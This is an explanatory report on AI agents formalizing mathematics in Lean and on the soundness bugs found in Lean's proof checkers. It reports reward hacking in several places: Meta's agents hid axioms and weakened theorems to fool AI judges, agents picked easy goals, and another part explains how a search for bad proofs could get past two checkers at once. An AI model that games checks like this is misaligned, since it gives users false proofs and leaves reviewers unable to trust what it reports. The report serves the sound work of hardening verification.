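Lean treats these numbers as whole numbers unless told otherwise, and division of whole numbers rounds down. The theorem therefore says 0 < 1, which doesn't help someone who needs the fraction one half. Poiroux replied that this kind of problem had happened a few times. In later steps, Gauss sometimes skipped such lemmas and sometimes used them.

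Kontorovich (2025) recounts in *The Shape of Math To Come* that Christian Szegedy, who led the team behind Gauss, told him wrong statements don't matter, because people will discover and correct the useful ones by using them. Kontorovich was not persuaded, and feels that he must take personal responsibility for any formal statement. He had reason to be careful after trying AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on open tasks from the community project in May 2025. AlphaProof looks for a proof of each statement and of its negation at the same time, and it disproved "embarrassingly many" of the statements he had written, usually because he had left out an assumption.

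Szegedy's argument is reasonable for intermediate lemmas. If a lemma amounts to 0 < 1, the error will show up when a later proof needs one half. But no later proof in the project uses the final theorem, so a mistake in its statement could go unnoticed. Somebody has to read that statement, and Poiroux said people had checked the critical statements by hand.

### How much of this was automatic?

Kontorovich called this way of working "quasi-autoformalization" and divided it into four roles. A decomposer breaks a written argument into small steps, a translator puts the steps into Lean with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and a solver fills in the proofs. A conductor looks at the failures and decides which of the others should try again. The "quasi" means that a person may step in wherever that is quicker.

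He illustrates the decomposer's job with the textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The textbook needs only a few lines, but it never explains why, for instance, a whole number that is not even must have the form 2k + 1. The AI model Claude broke the argument into 11 small lemmas, and the finished Lean proof had 140 lines. (A conductor who searched Mathlib would have found the theorem there already, and could have replaced all 140 lines with a citation.)

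In the strong prime number theorem project, Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Math Inc., was the decomposer, and Gauss did the translating and solving. Gauss shared the conductor's role with people, diagnosing its own failures while they decided how to change the plan. Most of the Lean code was therefore AI-generated, but it is misleading to say that an AI system formalized the theorem on its own.

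Math Inc. described the human part as "targeted human scaffolding", which some readers of the blueprint thought too modest. Adam Topaz, who worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, found the result really impressive but thought it generous to call the blueprint "high level", because most of its lemmas were steps that a mathematician would leave unstated. Matthew Ballard also found the human guidance pretty thorough. In slides from the Topos Institute (2026), the head of a mathematics programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, said that progress in 2025 had been amazing, but that people had still corrected the translations and spelled out the proofs by hand.

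The amount of detail determines who could use such a system. Lichtman and Han hoped that Gauss would help mathematicians who do not write formal code. Such mathematicians would not have had to write Lean, but they would have had to write down hundreds of steps they normally skip and know the proof well enough to add more when Gauss got stuck. Rute doubted that the approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem at that time, and joked that Lichtman would first have to learn the proof.

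### First reactions to the code

Lean experts congratulated the company and then began reading the code. "Those are some monster proof bodies," wrote Ballard, who also asked how much of the terabytes of memory Gauss used could have been saved by stating its lemmas more abstractly. David Renshaw ran a tool that, at each step of a proof, tries to finish it with a single existing theorem. Its top findings included a lemma that duplicated another in the project and two that followed trivially from results in Mathlib.

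Other complaints concerned the code's design. Filippo Nuccio searched it for the words `structure` and `class`, which Lean users need to group related data and properties into a new concept, and found neither. He thought a human team would have invented such concepts in a project of this size. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic and some trivial, and suspected that Math Inc. had chosen a theorem that needs few new ones. Wrenna Robson called the code "ugly work" and its design "bad to the point of being nearly useless", though she attributed this to training rather than any fundamental limit. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa blamed the instructions, because in his experience AI systems write flat code unless told to use abstractions.

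This affects what others can do with the code, but not whether the theorem is proved. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, so old proofs stop compiling. Kim Morrison noticed that one of Gauss's files already failed with newer versions, and considered it essential that agents like Gauss can repair their own proofs after an upgrade.

The community project was the most obvious user of Gauss's code. The day after the announcement, Kontorovich (2025), in *Merging with Morph*, asked for a volunteer to merge the two codebases. As far as he could tell, his project lacked only the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, so he guessed that it would need about 1,000 of the 22,000 lines he counted in Gauss's code. Johan Commelin asked what licence covered the code, as he could see none in the repository.

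Even that small transfer took time. In January 2026, Rossi wanted to write a proof of a lemma about derivatives and saw that the blueprint marked it as taken from Math Inc. He asked in *Math-Inc Pulls* (Rossi, 2026) whether the project's members still wanted their own version. Kontorovich answered that he thought another mathematician was already working on one.

There was a social downside too. Shuhao Song, who had formalized the strong theorem in Isabelle with Bowen Yao, had claimed the Borel–Carathéodory task for the Lean project. When Song was "scooped", Kontorovich apologized to him. Rute pointed out that many volunteers had joined to learn Lean, and that an AI company could now finish their next exercise before they did. He asked Kevin Buzzard how he would feel if Math Inc. did the same with Fermat's Last Theorem, and Buzzard replied, "I would be elated!" Buzzard was less sure that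 such agents could write good definitions, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs many of them.

### Eighteen months and three weeks

Math Inc. presented Gauss as condensing "many months or years" of work into a few weeks. According to Rute, the company compared its three weeks with the 18 months the community project had taken. That would make Gauss about 26 times faster, but the two figures measure different things.

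The 18 months run from the start of the project to the medium version, including the weak form, which took less than ten weeks, and the detour through Dirichlet's theorem. This is calendar time, and until the workshop the volunteers worked in spare hours on weekends, according to the Simons Foundation. At three hours a weekend, a volunteer would need about 13 weekends to match the hours one participant worked in the second week of the workshop. Many of the volunteers were also learning, and Rute thought that the experts who had formalized the plain theorem in other systems had probably worked faster.

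Gauss started with the volunteers' definitions, some of their proofs, and their final argument, which needed a new exponent. The project had also led its members and others to add Fourier analysis to Mathlib. We can't tell from the three weeks how many hours Math Inc.'s mathematicians spent on the blueprint. One participant in the thread asked what the run had cost, and the company did not answer there.

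Some of the differences favour Gauss. The strong form is harder than the medium one, and most of the new code is complex analysis that Lean did not have. At the pace of the Kepler project, one person would take a year to write 25,000 lines, although Gauss's code was wordier than a person's would have been.

Song and Yao's work is a fairer comparison, because they had the same target and were skilled at the job. According to Kontorovich, they took about a month, with a much larger library of complex analysis to build on. Gauss was somewhat faster, taking three weeks. It had a smaller library, but it also had the volunteers' proofs and a mathematician to break up the steps.

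## Sphere packing, textbooks and community projects, January to August 2026

Gauss's next large job was to formalize a sphere-packing theorem that had helped Maryna Viazovska win a Fields Medal. People had been formalizing it for almost two years, and Gauss finished the proof in February 2026, before they knew that Math Inc. was still working on it. In the same months, other groups used agents on textbooks, differential equations and gaps between primes. Community projects then had to decide how to handle code that arrived faster than anyone could read it.

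### The densest packings in 8 and 24 dimensions

The Kepler conjecture concerns how much of three-dimensional space equal balls can fill, and the same question makes sense in any dimension. In 2016, Viazovska proved that the densest arrangement in 8 dimensions is the E8 lattice, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Soon afterwards, she and four colleagues proved that the densest arrangement in 24 dimensions is the Leech lattice, which fills about 0.19%.

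E8 starts from the points in 8 dimensions whose coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum. In three dimensions, the same rule gives the cannonball pyramid. Neighbouring points are √2 apart. The point (½, ½, …, ½) lies in a gap, and its distance from the nearest points is √(n/4) in n dimensions. That distance is about 0.87 in three dimensions, which leaves no room for another ball, but exactly √2 in 8 dimensions. A second copy of the arrangement, shifted by ½ in every coordinate, therefore fits into the gaps of the first, and the two copies together are E8.

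The hard part is to show that nothing beats E8. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had published a method in 2003. Scale the packing so that the centres are at least 1 apart, and suppose for simplicity that they form a lattice with one centre per volume V. A standard identity, Poisson summation, equates the sum of a function f over the lattice with 1/V times the sum of its Fourier transform f̂ over a related lattice. Now choose f so that f(x) ≤ 0 whenever |x| ≥ 1, while f̂ is never negative and f̂(0) is positive. The sum of f is then at most f(0), and the sum of f̂ is at least f̂(0), which gives

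1/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0).

This limits how many balls fit into a given volume. (The full theorem also covers packings that are not lattices.)

For the limit to match E8 exactly, f must be zero at every lattice point except the origin, and so must f̂ on the related lattice. This is difficult because changing f also changes f̂. Viazovska built f from two pieces, a and b, using modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and turns b into −b, so, leaving out constants, f = a + b has the transform a − b. The conditions on the signs of f and f̂ then reduce to two inequalities between modular forms.

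### Dimension 8, from a blueprint

Viazovska began to formalize the 8-dimensional proof in March 2024 with Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student at her university, EPFL in Lausanne. Others joined them, including Bhavik Mehta, who had checked Trinity's definitions. The Lean community's *SpherePacking 1* explains that the team kept the code private until 13 June 2025 to protect Hariharan's master's thesis. After that, volunteers could claim tasks from the blueprint.

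By early 2026, the project had about 20,000 lines. People had written the definitions and the final statement:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

The left side is the greatest density that any packing in 8 dimensions can reach. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that the main gap was a proof that the Fourier transform acts on a and b as claimed. That argument moves an integral from one path in the complex plane to another, and the path touches the real line, where the modular forms are undefined. Mathlib could do this for rectangles but not for the path in this proof.

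Gauss took five days to prove this and everything else that remained. According to Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the human team had expected to need six more months with existing tools.

Gauss worked from the team's blueprint and Lean code. The blueprint departs from Viazovska's 2016 paper, mainly by using team member Seewoo Lee's later proof of the two inequalities. In April, Hariharan and colleagues were still finding out how closely Gauss had followed the blueprint. Lean has checked the theorem, but not the 2016 paper line by line.

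### Dimension 24, from the paper

Nobody wrote a blueprint for the 24-dimensional proof. "We only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," said Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. Gauss took two weeks, searching the literature as needed. Five months earlier, mathematicians had to break the strong prime number theorem into steps that most authors would leave unstated.

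Gauss had a good starting point, however. The 24-dimensional proof uses similar techniques to the 8-dimensional one, and the 8-dimensional code already contained much of the theory of modular forms. The human team's definition of a sphere packing works in every dimension. Gauss presumably had to write its own definition of the Leech lattice, and anyone relying on the theorem has to check that definition.

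Published line counts for the two proofs disagree, mostly because they cover different stages of the work:

| Code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Dimension 8, before Gauss's five-day run | about 20,000 |
| Dimension 8, after the run | about 80,000 |
| Dimension 8, after pruning | 60,000 or 70,000 |
| Dimension 24, after pruning | about 120,000 |
| Both dimensions, at their largest | 500,000 |
| Both dimensions, as released | about 200,000 |

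Hariharan and colleagues count 60,000 lines before the 24-dimensional proof, while Math Inc. counts 70,000, perhaps at a slightly different date. Adding 120,000 to either gives about 200,000. Math Inc. uses the figures of 500,000 and 200,000 for both dimensions together, and only that reading fits the other counts. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* instead assigns more than 200,000 lines to dimension 24 alone, and Hales likewise treats both figures as counts for dimension 24. Most of the 500,000 lines must still have been for dimension 24, since the joint account says the 8-dimensional code never needed more than about 80,000.

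### The dispute over dimension 8

In the autumn of 2025, several AI companies approached Hariharan's team, looking for problems on which to test their products. The team welcomed them and added AI-written code after revising it to meet the project's standards. Math Inc. contributed in this way in November and then stopped communicating. Hariharan told Scientific American that his team did not know how far the company had got, or whether it was still working on the project. On 21 January 2026, Hariharan, Lee and Birkbeck (2026) were still presenting the remaining problems in *Progress on the Sphere Packing Project*.

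A few weeks later, Hariharan learned that Gauss had solved them. He had by then become a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, where Jeremy Avigad works. Avigad also directs a US institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) recalls Hariharan turning up at the office door "looking pale". Avigad writes that the company chose to work in secret and used a lot of computing power to get an attention-grabbing result. Matthew Ballard, who was among the first to comment on Gauss's earlier code, called it a "drive-by proving".

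The human team worried about credit, since most members were early in their careers and Gauss had relied on almost two years of their planning. Avigad thought it would be worse if the company declared the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so he considered the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The participants wanted to understand her argument better and build a library for later work, and there would be little incentive to tidy the code once someone else had announced the result. Hariharan's team had also planned to use part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis.

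Poiroux said Math Inc. had been too small to improve Gauss and work on the sphere-packing project at the same time, so it had chosen to improve Gauss. It then tested the new version on Viazovska's proof and was astonished when it produced the whole formal proof. He conceded that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences, and that outsiders might think it had hidden its progress on purpose. He promised to be more careful, but did not accept that the secrecy was deliberate.

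Nobody at Math Inc. wrote to the team before starting on the rest of the team's project. A busy start-up may well neglect its correspondence for a few weeks, but that does not explain this omission. Math Inc. also describes completing the project as a goal it had set itself, which is hard to reconcile with a test that succeeded unexpectedly.

Maintainers of Lean's libraries helped the team respond, and the company agreed to share the credit and help revise the code. Its announcement names the team and describes the blueprint. Poiroux became a co-author of the joint paper, and by the end of March his colleague Jared Duker Lichtman had written in the abstract for his talk *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) that Gauss had "assisted" the team. Avigad was cautiously optimistic but thought it too early to say how the collaboration would turn out. The human project continued. In his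 slides for an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (Hariharan, 2026), Hariharan calls the next stage "canonising" the verification, and EPFL's *AI for Math* lists a week-long sphere-packing hackathon in November that Lee helped organize.

### Topology for about $100

Mathlib still lacks much textbook material, so textbooks are obvious candidates to formalize in bulk. Josef Urban has worked on autoformalization since 2014, when he expected it to take 25 years. He showed that one person could now formalize much of a textbook with an ordinary AI subscription.

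*130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes how an AI agent formalized material from the general topology part (241 pages in 39 sections) of James Munkres's textbook. The agent ran mostly on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and wrote its proofs in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant based on set theory. Urban wrote a file of working rules and a script that monitored the agent's screen. Whenever the screen had not changed for 60 seconds, the script sent the same short prompt, telling the agent to read the rules and keep working. It did this perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 times between 22 December and 4 January. Some of the rules mention earlier accidents. For example, the rule against discarding useful work notes that the agent once threw away 9,000 lines, more than a day's output.

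The cost of about $100 is half of one month's subscription fee. A tool estimated that just three days of the same usage would have cost close to $900 at metered rates, so the low cost depended on the subscription's generous terms.

The longest proof, over 10,000 lines, was for part of the Tietze extension theorem. This theorem takes a continuous function on a closed part of a suitable space, with values in an interval, and extends it continuously to the whole space. The textbook builds the extension as an infinite sum in which each new term reduces the remaining error by a third. Proving that the sum is continuous requires facts about uniform convergence, but the theorem is in section 35 of the book and the closest material is in section 43. Without these facts, the agent wrote out the terms one by one, up to the twelfth, although no finite number would have been enough. This took almost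 four hours and added more than 4,500 lines. Near the end of this stretch, the agent tried to move the later material ahead of the theorem, but this failed because the material relied on a definition that still came later in the file. Another attempt soon afterwards worked, and the agent finished the proof.

Megalodon checked the proofs, but the statements were checked less rigorously. Early on, the agent sometimes formalized a special case instead of the general theorem, and Urban had to tell it to look for such inaccuracies. The paper's assessment of 30 major results came from ChatGPT itself, and Urban warns that it may be wrong. The formalization was also incomplete in January. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a second attempt, in a better-known proof assistant, that covered all 39 sections in 85,472 lines with no gaps. It took 24 active days,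 and about 83% of the interaction with the agent was automated. People intervened mainly to correct recurring problems, such as the agent's tendency to choose easy goals.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

Meta worked on a much larger scale. In March, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* that 30,000 agents had formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics in a week, producing 130,000 lines of Lean. They estimated that the work cost no more than paying a team of human experts would have. In May, some of the same researchers released ATLAS, a library of about 484,000 lines of code drawn from 26 openly available textbooks.

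In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) first had a program list the statements in each book that could be formalized. It found 4,007, and the agents formalized 2,855 of them (71.3%) but did not finish any book. They formalized 175 of the 177 statements in a real analysis course but only 74 of the 185 in a course on Lie groups. The Lie groups course used about a quarter of all the computation, and the subject needs a great deal of groundwork that Mathlib lacks. The researchers stopped work on a book once each new success had become very expensive.

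A statement counted as a success only if the code compiled and three AI judges had independently graded it for faithfulness, proof integrity and code quality. The judges could use a dependency map to trace hidden gaps. These checks were necessary because the agents cheated by hiding axioms deep in the code and weakening theorems. They also sometimes gave a difficult object, such as a manifold, an oversimplified definition, which could spoil every theorem that used it.

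Human experts also inspected one book and agreed with the AI judges, which is encouraging, but one book is a small sample. Even if the judges were always right, the 71.3% figure may include theorems without complete proofs. A theorem could count as a success when it relied on another theorem from the book whose proof still contained `sorry`, and only the unproved theorem counted as a failure. The agents could also assume statements that the book gives without proof. If any successful theorem relied on one of these gaps, the share of theorems with complete proofs down to Lean's standard axioms is lower than 71.3%.

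### Elliptic equations and prime gaps

Meanwhile, specialists were using agents to formalize the central theorems of their own fields. In April, Armstrong and Kempe (2026), in *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser Theory in Lean*, presented what they believe is the first formal proof of a major theorem in the modern theory of partial differential equations. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, later used agents to translate a 145-page paper into Lean.

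The theory concerns equations such as ∇ · (A∇u) = 0. Here u could be the steady temperature at each point of a material, and A(x) the material's ability to conduct heat at x. If A varies smoothly, so does u. But A might jump from point to point, as in a fine mixture of metal and plastic. Ennio De Giorgi and John Nash independently proved in the 1950s that u is still continuous, provided that A stays between two positive bounds. The difference between u(x) and u(y) is at most a constant times |x − y|^α, for some α > 0, as long as x and y stay away from the boundary. The proofs use weak derivatives, which make sense even for functions with corners, and spaces of functions that have weak derivatives.

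A formalization can also accompany a new paper in this field. In October, *Coarse ellipticity and De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory in the optimal range* (2026) extended the theory, and its authors closely supervised AI agents that formalized the new results. The code restates the main theorems using only Mathlib's definitions, with Lean-checked proofs that connect the two versions. A reader can judge the restated theorems without learning the project's own definitions.

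The company Axiom Math formalized the prime gap theorem in August. The theorem's statement is easy to read: infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Yitang Zhang proved the first such bound, 70,000,000, in 2013. James Maynard reduced it to 600 by a different method, and a Polymath project then reduced it to 246.

The proof starts with 50 whole numbers h₁, …, h₅₀, the largest 246 more than the smallest. They are chosen so that for each prime there is some n for which the prime divides none of n + h₁, …, n + h₅₀. The numbers 0, 2 and 4 would fail because 3 always divides one of n, n + 2 and n + 4. The proof then gives each n between N and 2N a non-negative weight that tends to be large when many of the 50 numbers n + hᵢ are prime. If the weighted average number of primes among the 50 is more than 1, some n gives at least two primes, and these differ by at most 246.

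The proof estimates the average using the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which describes how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders on division by q, on average over many values of q. The theorem makes it possible to bring the average as close as desired to M/4, where M depends on how well the weights can be chosen. The proof therefore needs M to be greater than 4, and an exact computation shows that M is greater than 4.0043, which is just enough.

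Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues explain in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* that people first wrote a blueprint. Axiom's AI system then produced the Lean proofs, using Mathlib and the community's prime number theorem project, and the team reviewed and organized the code. Hariharan and Mehta helped write the blueprint, so this time mathematicians and a company planned the work together from the start. The blueprint, by Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, states that the formalization assumes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. Mathematicians have accepted that theorem since the 1960s, but in August Lean checked only that the bound of 246 follows from it.

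In August, *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered the record bound from 246 to 240, which needs only 49 numbers. In September, GPT-6 Astra helped establish a bound of 186. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) covered the controversy that followed, which this time was over a new theorem rather than a translation of an old one.

### Rules for AI contributions

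By the summer, people were also using AI to support the best-known community project, the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. The timeline in *About*, by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists a July *New Scientist* report on this use of AI.

Community projects usually require someone to approve new code before it is added. Reservoir's *Sphere Packing in Lean* asks contributors to submit changes as a pull request, which must pass automatic checks and be approved by a reviewer. This worked for the AI-written contributions of autumn 2025, which the team could read and revise. Gauss's final contribution was also a pull request, but it tripled the size of the project, even after pruning.

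Reviewers could no longer just read the changes and approve them. On the day of the announcement, Thomas Browning asked in the thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026) how Gauss had handled the awkward path that touches the real line. The two files where he expected the answer seemed to have disappeared, but he then noticed that whole folders had replaced them. Hariharan and colleagues found some proofs hundreds of lines long and others that established facts like 4 = 2 + 2. They note that producing the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000, and much of the cleanup remained.

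Tau Ceti, a library launched in July, collects AI-written mathematics that builds on Mathlib but stays outside it, so Mathlib's reviewers do not have to read it. According to Lean FRO, people own the roadmaps that set out what the library should contain, and AI systems review the code against published criteria. This spares human reviewers most of the reading but makes the library depend on the AI reviewers. Meta's researchers had already found that when their AI reviewers became stricter, the agents writing the proofs hid their axioms in subtler ways.

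## False proofs that the checker accepted, and the repairs, January to October 2026

An AI agent rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof can earn the reward either by proving the theorem or by finding a mistake in the checking software. Lean's kernel is much harder to fool than the AI reviewers that Meta's agents targeted, but in July and August 2026 people working with AI models found several errors in it. One of them allowed a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture to pass.

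Lean's official guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious as a precaution, because nobody knows what the code does until someone has looked at it.

### What a reader has to trust

Lean processes a file by running its tactics and other metaprograms (code that produces or changes Lean code), which can do anything that ordinary software can do on the user's computer. Kevin Buzzard explains on Xena that when Anthropic asked him to look at its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) because in theory it could have deleted all his files.

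A metaprogram can also interfere with the check itself, because it runs in the same process as the kernel and can alter the kernel's memory. Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, called this "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" on the Lean community's discussion board in 2023. Someone who sees only check marks in an editor is therefore trusting all of the following:

- Lean's logic
- the kernel
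- the compiler that turned the kernel's source code into a working program, and the runtime that manages its memory
- the operating system and the hardware
- every piece of code that ran while Lean processed the file and its imports

Lean's logic is the least worrying item. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated set theory into a close relative of Lean's type theory, and that type theory into set theory. The second translation needs extra axioms for "inaccessible cardinals", infinities so large that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot prove they exist. Later work showed that Lean's type theory is free of contradiction if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. In October, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved a stronger result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, that Lean's theory can prove any given statement about whole numbers and sets of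 whole numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, if and only if this extended set theory can.

Lean's compiler and runtime have bugs, like other software. In April, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* discussed lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. A bug hunt found no errors in the proved code, but it found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

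### The comparator

In May 2025, Jason Rute, who questioned how much of Gauss's work was automatic, was worried about training AI systems on Lean's checking results. He pointed out on the Lean community's board that a report of no errors means little if the theorem has disappeared from the file. A proper test would also have to list the axioms and compare the theorems before and after. He wanted a test that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs and proof bounties, and thought any flaw in it should shock people as much as a kernel bug.

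In January 2026, Hanson posted a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed SafeVerify, a program for checking untrusted proofs (*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*).

The comparator is the Lean FRO's version of such a test, originally built for AIMO, a series of AI mathematics competitions. The user supplies a trusted "challenge" file containing the theorem's statement, with `sorry` for a proof. The AI system supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then does the following:

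1. It builds each file inside a sandbox, so that code in the solution cannot tamper with the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the results as data, which the kernel can check without running any of the author's code.
3. It confirms that the theorem's statement is the same in both files, along with every definition the statement depends on. An agent that had quietly redefined "even" to include 7 would fail here.
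4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks, through an external checker called nanoda.

This means the user no longer has to trust the author's code, provided that the sandbox contains it. The sandbox had a known weakness, which the recommended command works around. The user must also avoid compiling the solution before the test, because its code could then alter the challenge file.

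The comparator can still accept a useless answer. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false and leaves a blank for the answer. A solution can fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and then prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if it is true. This example is from Lean's documentation, according to which somebody must look at any answer of this kind. Lean's own leaderboard for AI formalization gives no credit for readable code, and a solution only has to be correct and pass the comparator.

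External checkers reduce reliance on the next item on the list, the official kernel. That kernel is written in C++, while Chris Bailey's nanoda is written in Rust and Mario Carneiro's lean4lean in Lean itself. According to *Lean4Lean* (2026), lean4lean can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. A user who runs nanoda alongside the official kernel needs only one of the two to be correct. In a June talk, Lean (2026) also presented this as a way to find bugs, because any disagreement between kernels means one of them has a mistake.

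### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Patrick Hulin found the first kernel bug of July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The comparator was unaffected, according to *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the Lean Language Reference's notes for the release that fixed the bug.

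Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a more serious case, an AI-assisted repository containing a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has never found an exception. Kumar's proof had no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

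On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of `False`, a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by another list. Some definitions are nested, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel replaces a nested definition with a simpler auxiliary one and checks the replacement. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that some parts of the original definition, which played no role in the data, disappeared during the replacement, so the kernel never checked them and could miss a malformed expression in them.

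Ordinary users could not have triggered this by accident, because the part of Lean that reads their files does check those expressions, but a metaprogram can skip that part and send a definition straight to the kernel. Running the comparator with only Lean's kernel did not protect against this, because the bad definition was still there after the export.

Nanoda did check the spot that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it fail to verify a name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's proof had been tested on an older version. The proof passed both checkers because the spot that the kernel skipped held an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from it.

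The proof needed two bugs, which came to light within a week of each other. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had become good enough to find this sort of bug.

### Why two checkers can fail together

De Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. The protection this gives depends on who is looking for the bugs.

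Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, and that their mistakes are unrelated. (These rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.) Out of a million bad proofs, the first checker accepts about 1,000, and the second accepts about one of those. Treating the mistakes as unrelated is reasonable for human slips, which have nothing to do with the checkers' weak points.

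Now suppose that an AI system generates a million different bad proofs and submits one only if it passes both checkers. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If a bad proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, the chance that at least one passes in three million attempts is 95%. The system submits only proofs that have passed both, so the reader learns nothing by running the checkers again. The one-in-a-million figure applies to proofs chosen without regard to the checkers, not to proofs selected because they passed.

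A search could find a weakness in the first checker in about 1,000 attempts, find one in the second in another 1,000, and then combine the two in a single proof. This would take about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. Kumar's proof combined two such weaknesses, whether or not the AI model searched for them separately.

Checkers that share code can also fail together even without a search for a proof that fools them all. When lean4lean has inherited a bug from the official kernel, adding lean4lean to the test won't stop a proof that uses that bug.

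In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts staged to look that way. Successful cheating would be hard to detect at first, but once the bug is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel, and those that depended on the bug will fail.

### The August bug hunt

The Lean FRO also searched the Lean kernel for bugs using an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. The model found more programming mistakes, none of which affected nanoda.

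Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, contained 12 changes to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* identifies five of them as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth as a fix for a possible one. Two others concern mistakes not known to affect soundness, and the remaining four make the kernel more robust. Only two of the soundness bugs, the Collatz bug and one from Selsam's search, could get past the comparator when it used Lean's kernel alone. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped both.

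The comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default and picks up new versions daily. This addresses the part of the Collatz problem that came from people using an old copy of a checker after it had been repaired. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* had already urged anyone who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.

### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

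In September, the security company Trail of Bits used a different kind of flaw to produce a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug this time, but the editor still displayed the usual check marks beside the proof.

The flaw involved native evaluation. Some proofs depend on long calculations, which the kernel carries out slowly because it treats them as logic. Lean also lets users compile a calculation into machine code, run it quickly and add the answer as an axiom. The reader must then trust the compiler and every fast implementation that replaces a function's logical definition.

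Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string, and whose logical definition and compiled code disagreed. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Combining the two results proves that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The Lean team merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

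Readers who ran `#print axioms` would have seen four axioms instead of three. The comparator would also have rejected the proof, unless its user had permitted the extra axiom. Lean's guide already included a warning about this possibility, so the episode mostly shows that readers shouldn't rely on check marks.

### Paulson's criticism of large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the Collatz affair showed that Lean's design was wrong. He said he wasn't gloating, because Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he objects to the proofs that Lean stores and to how much its kernel has to do.

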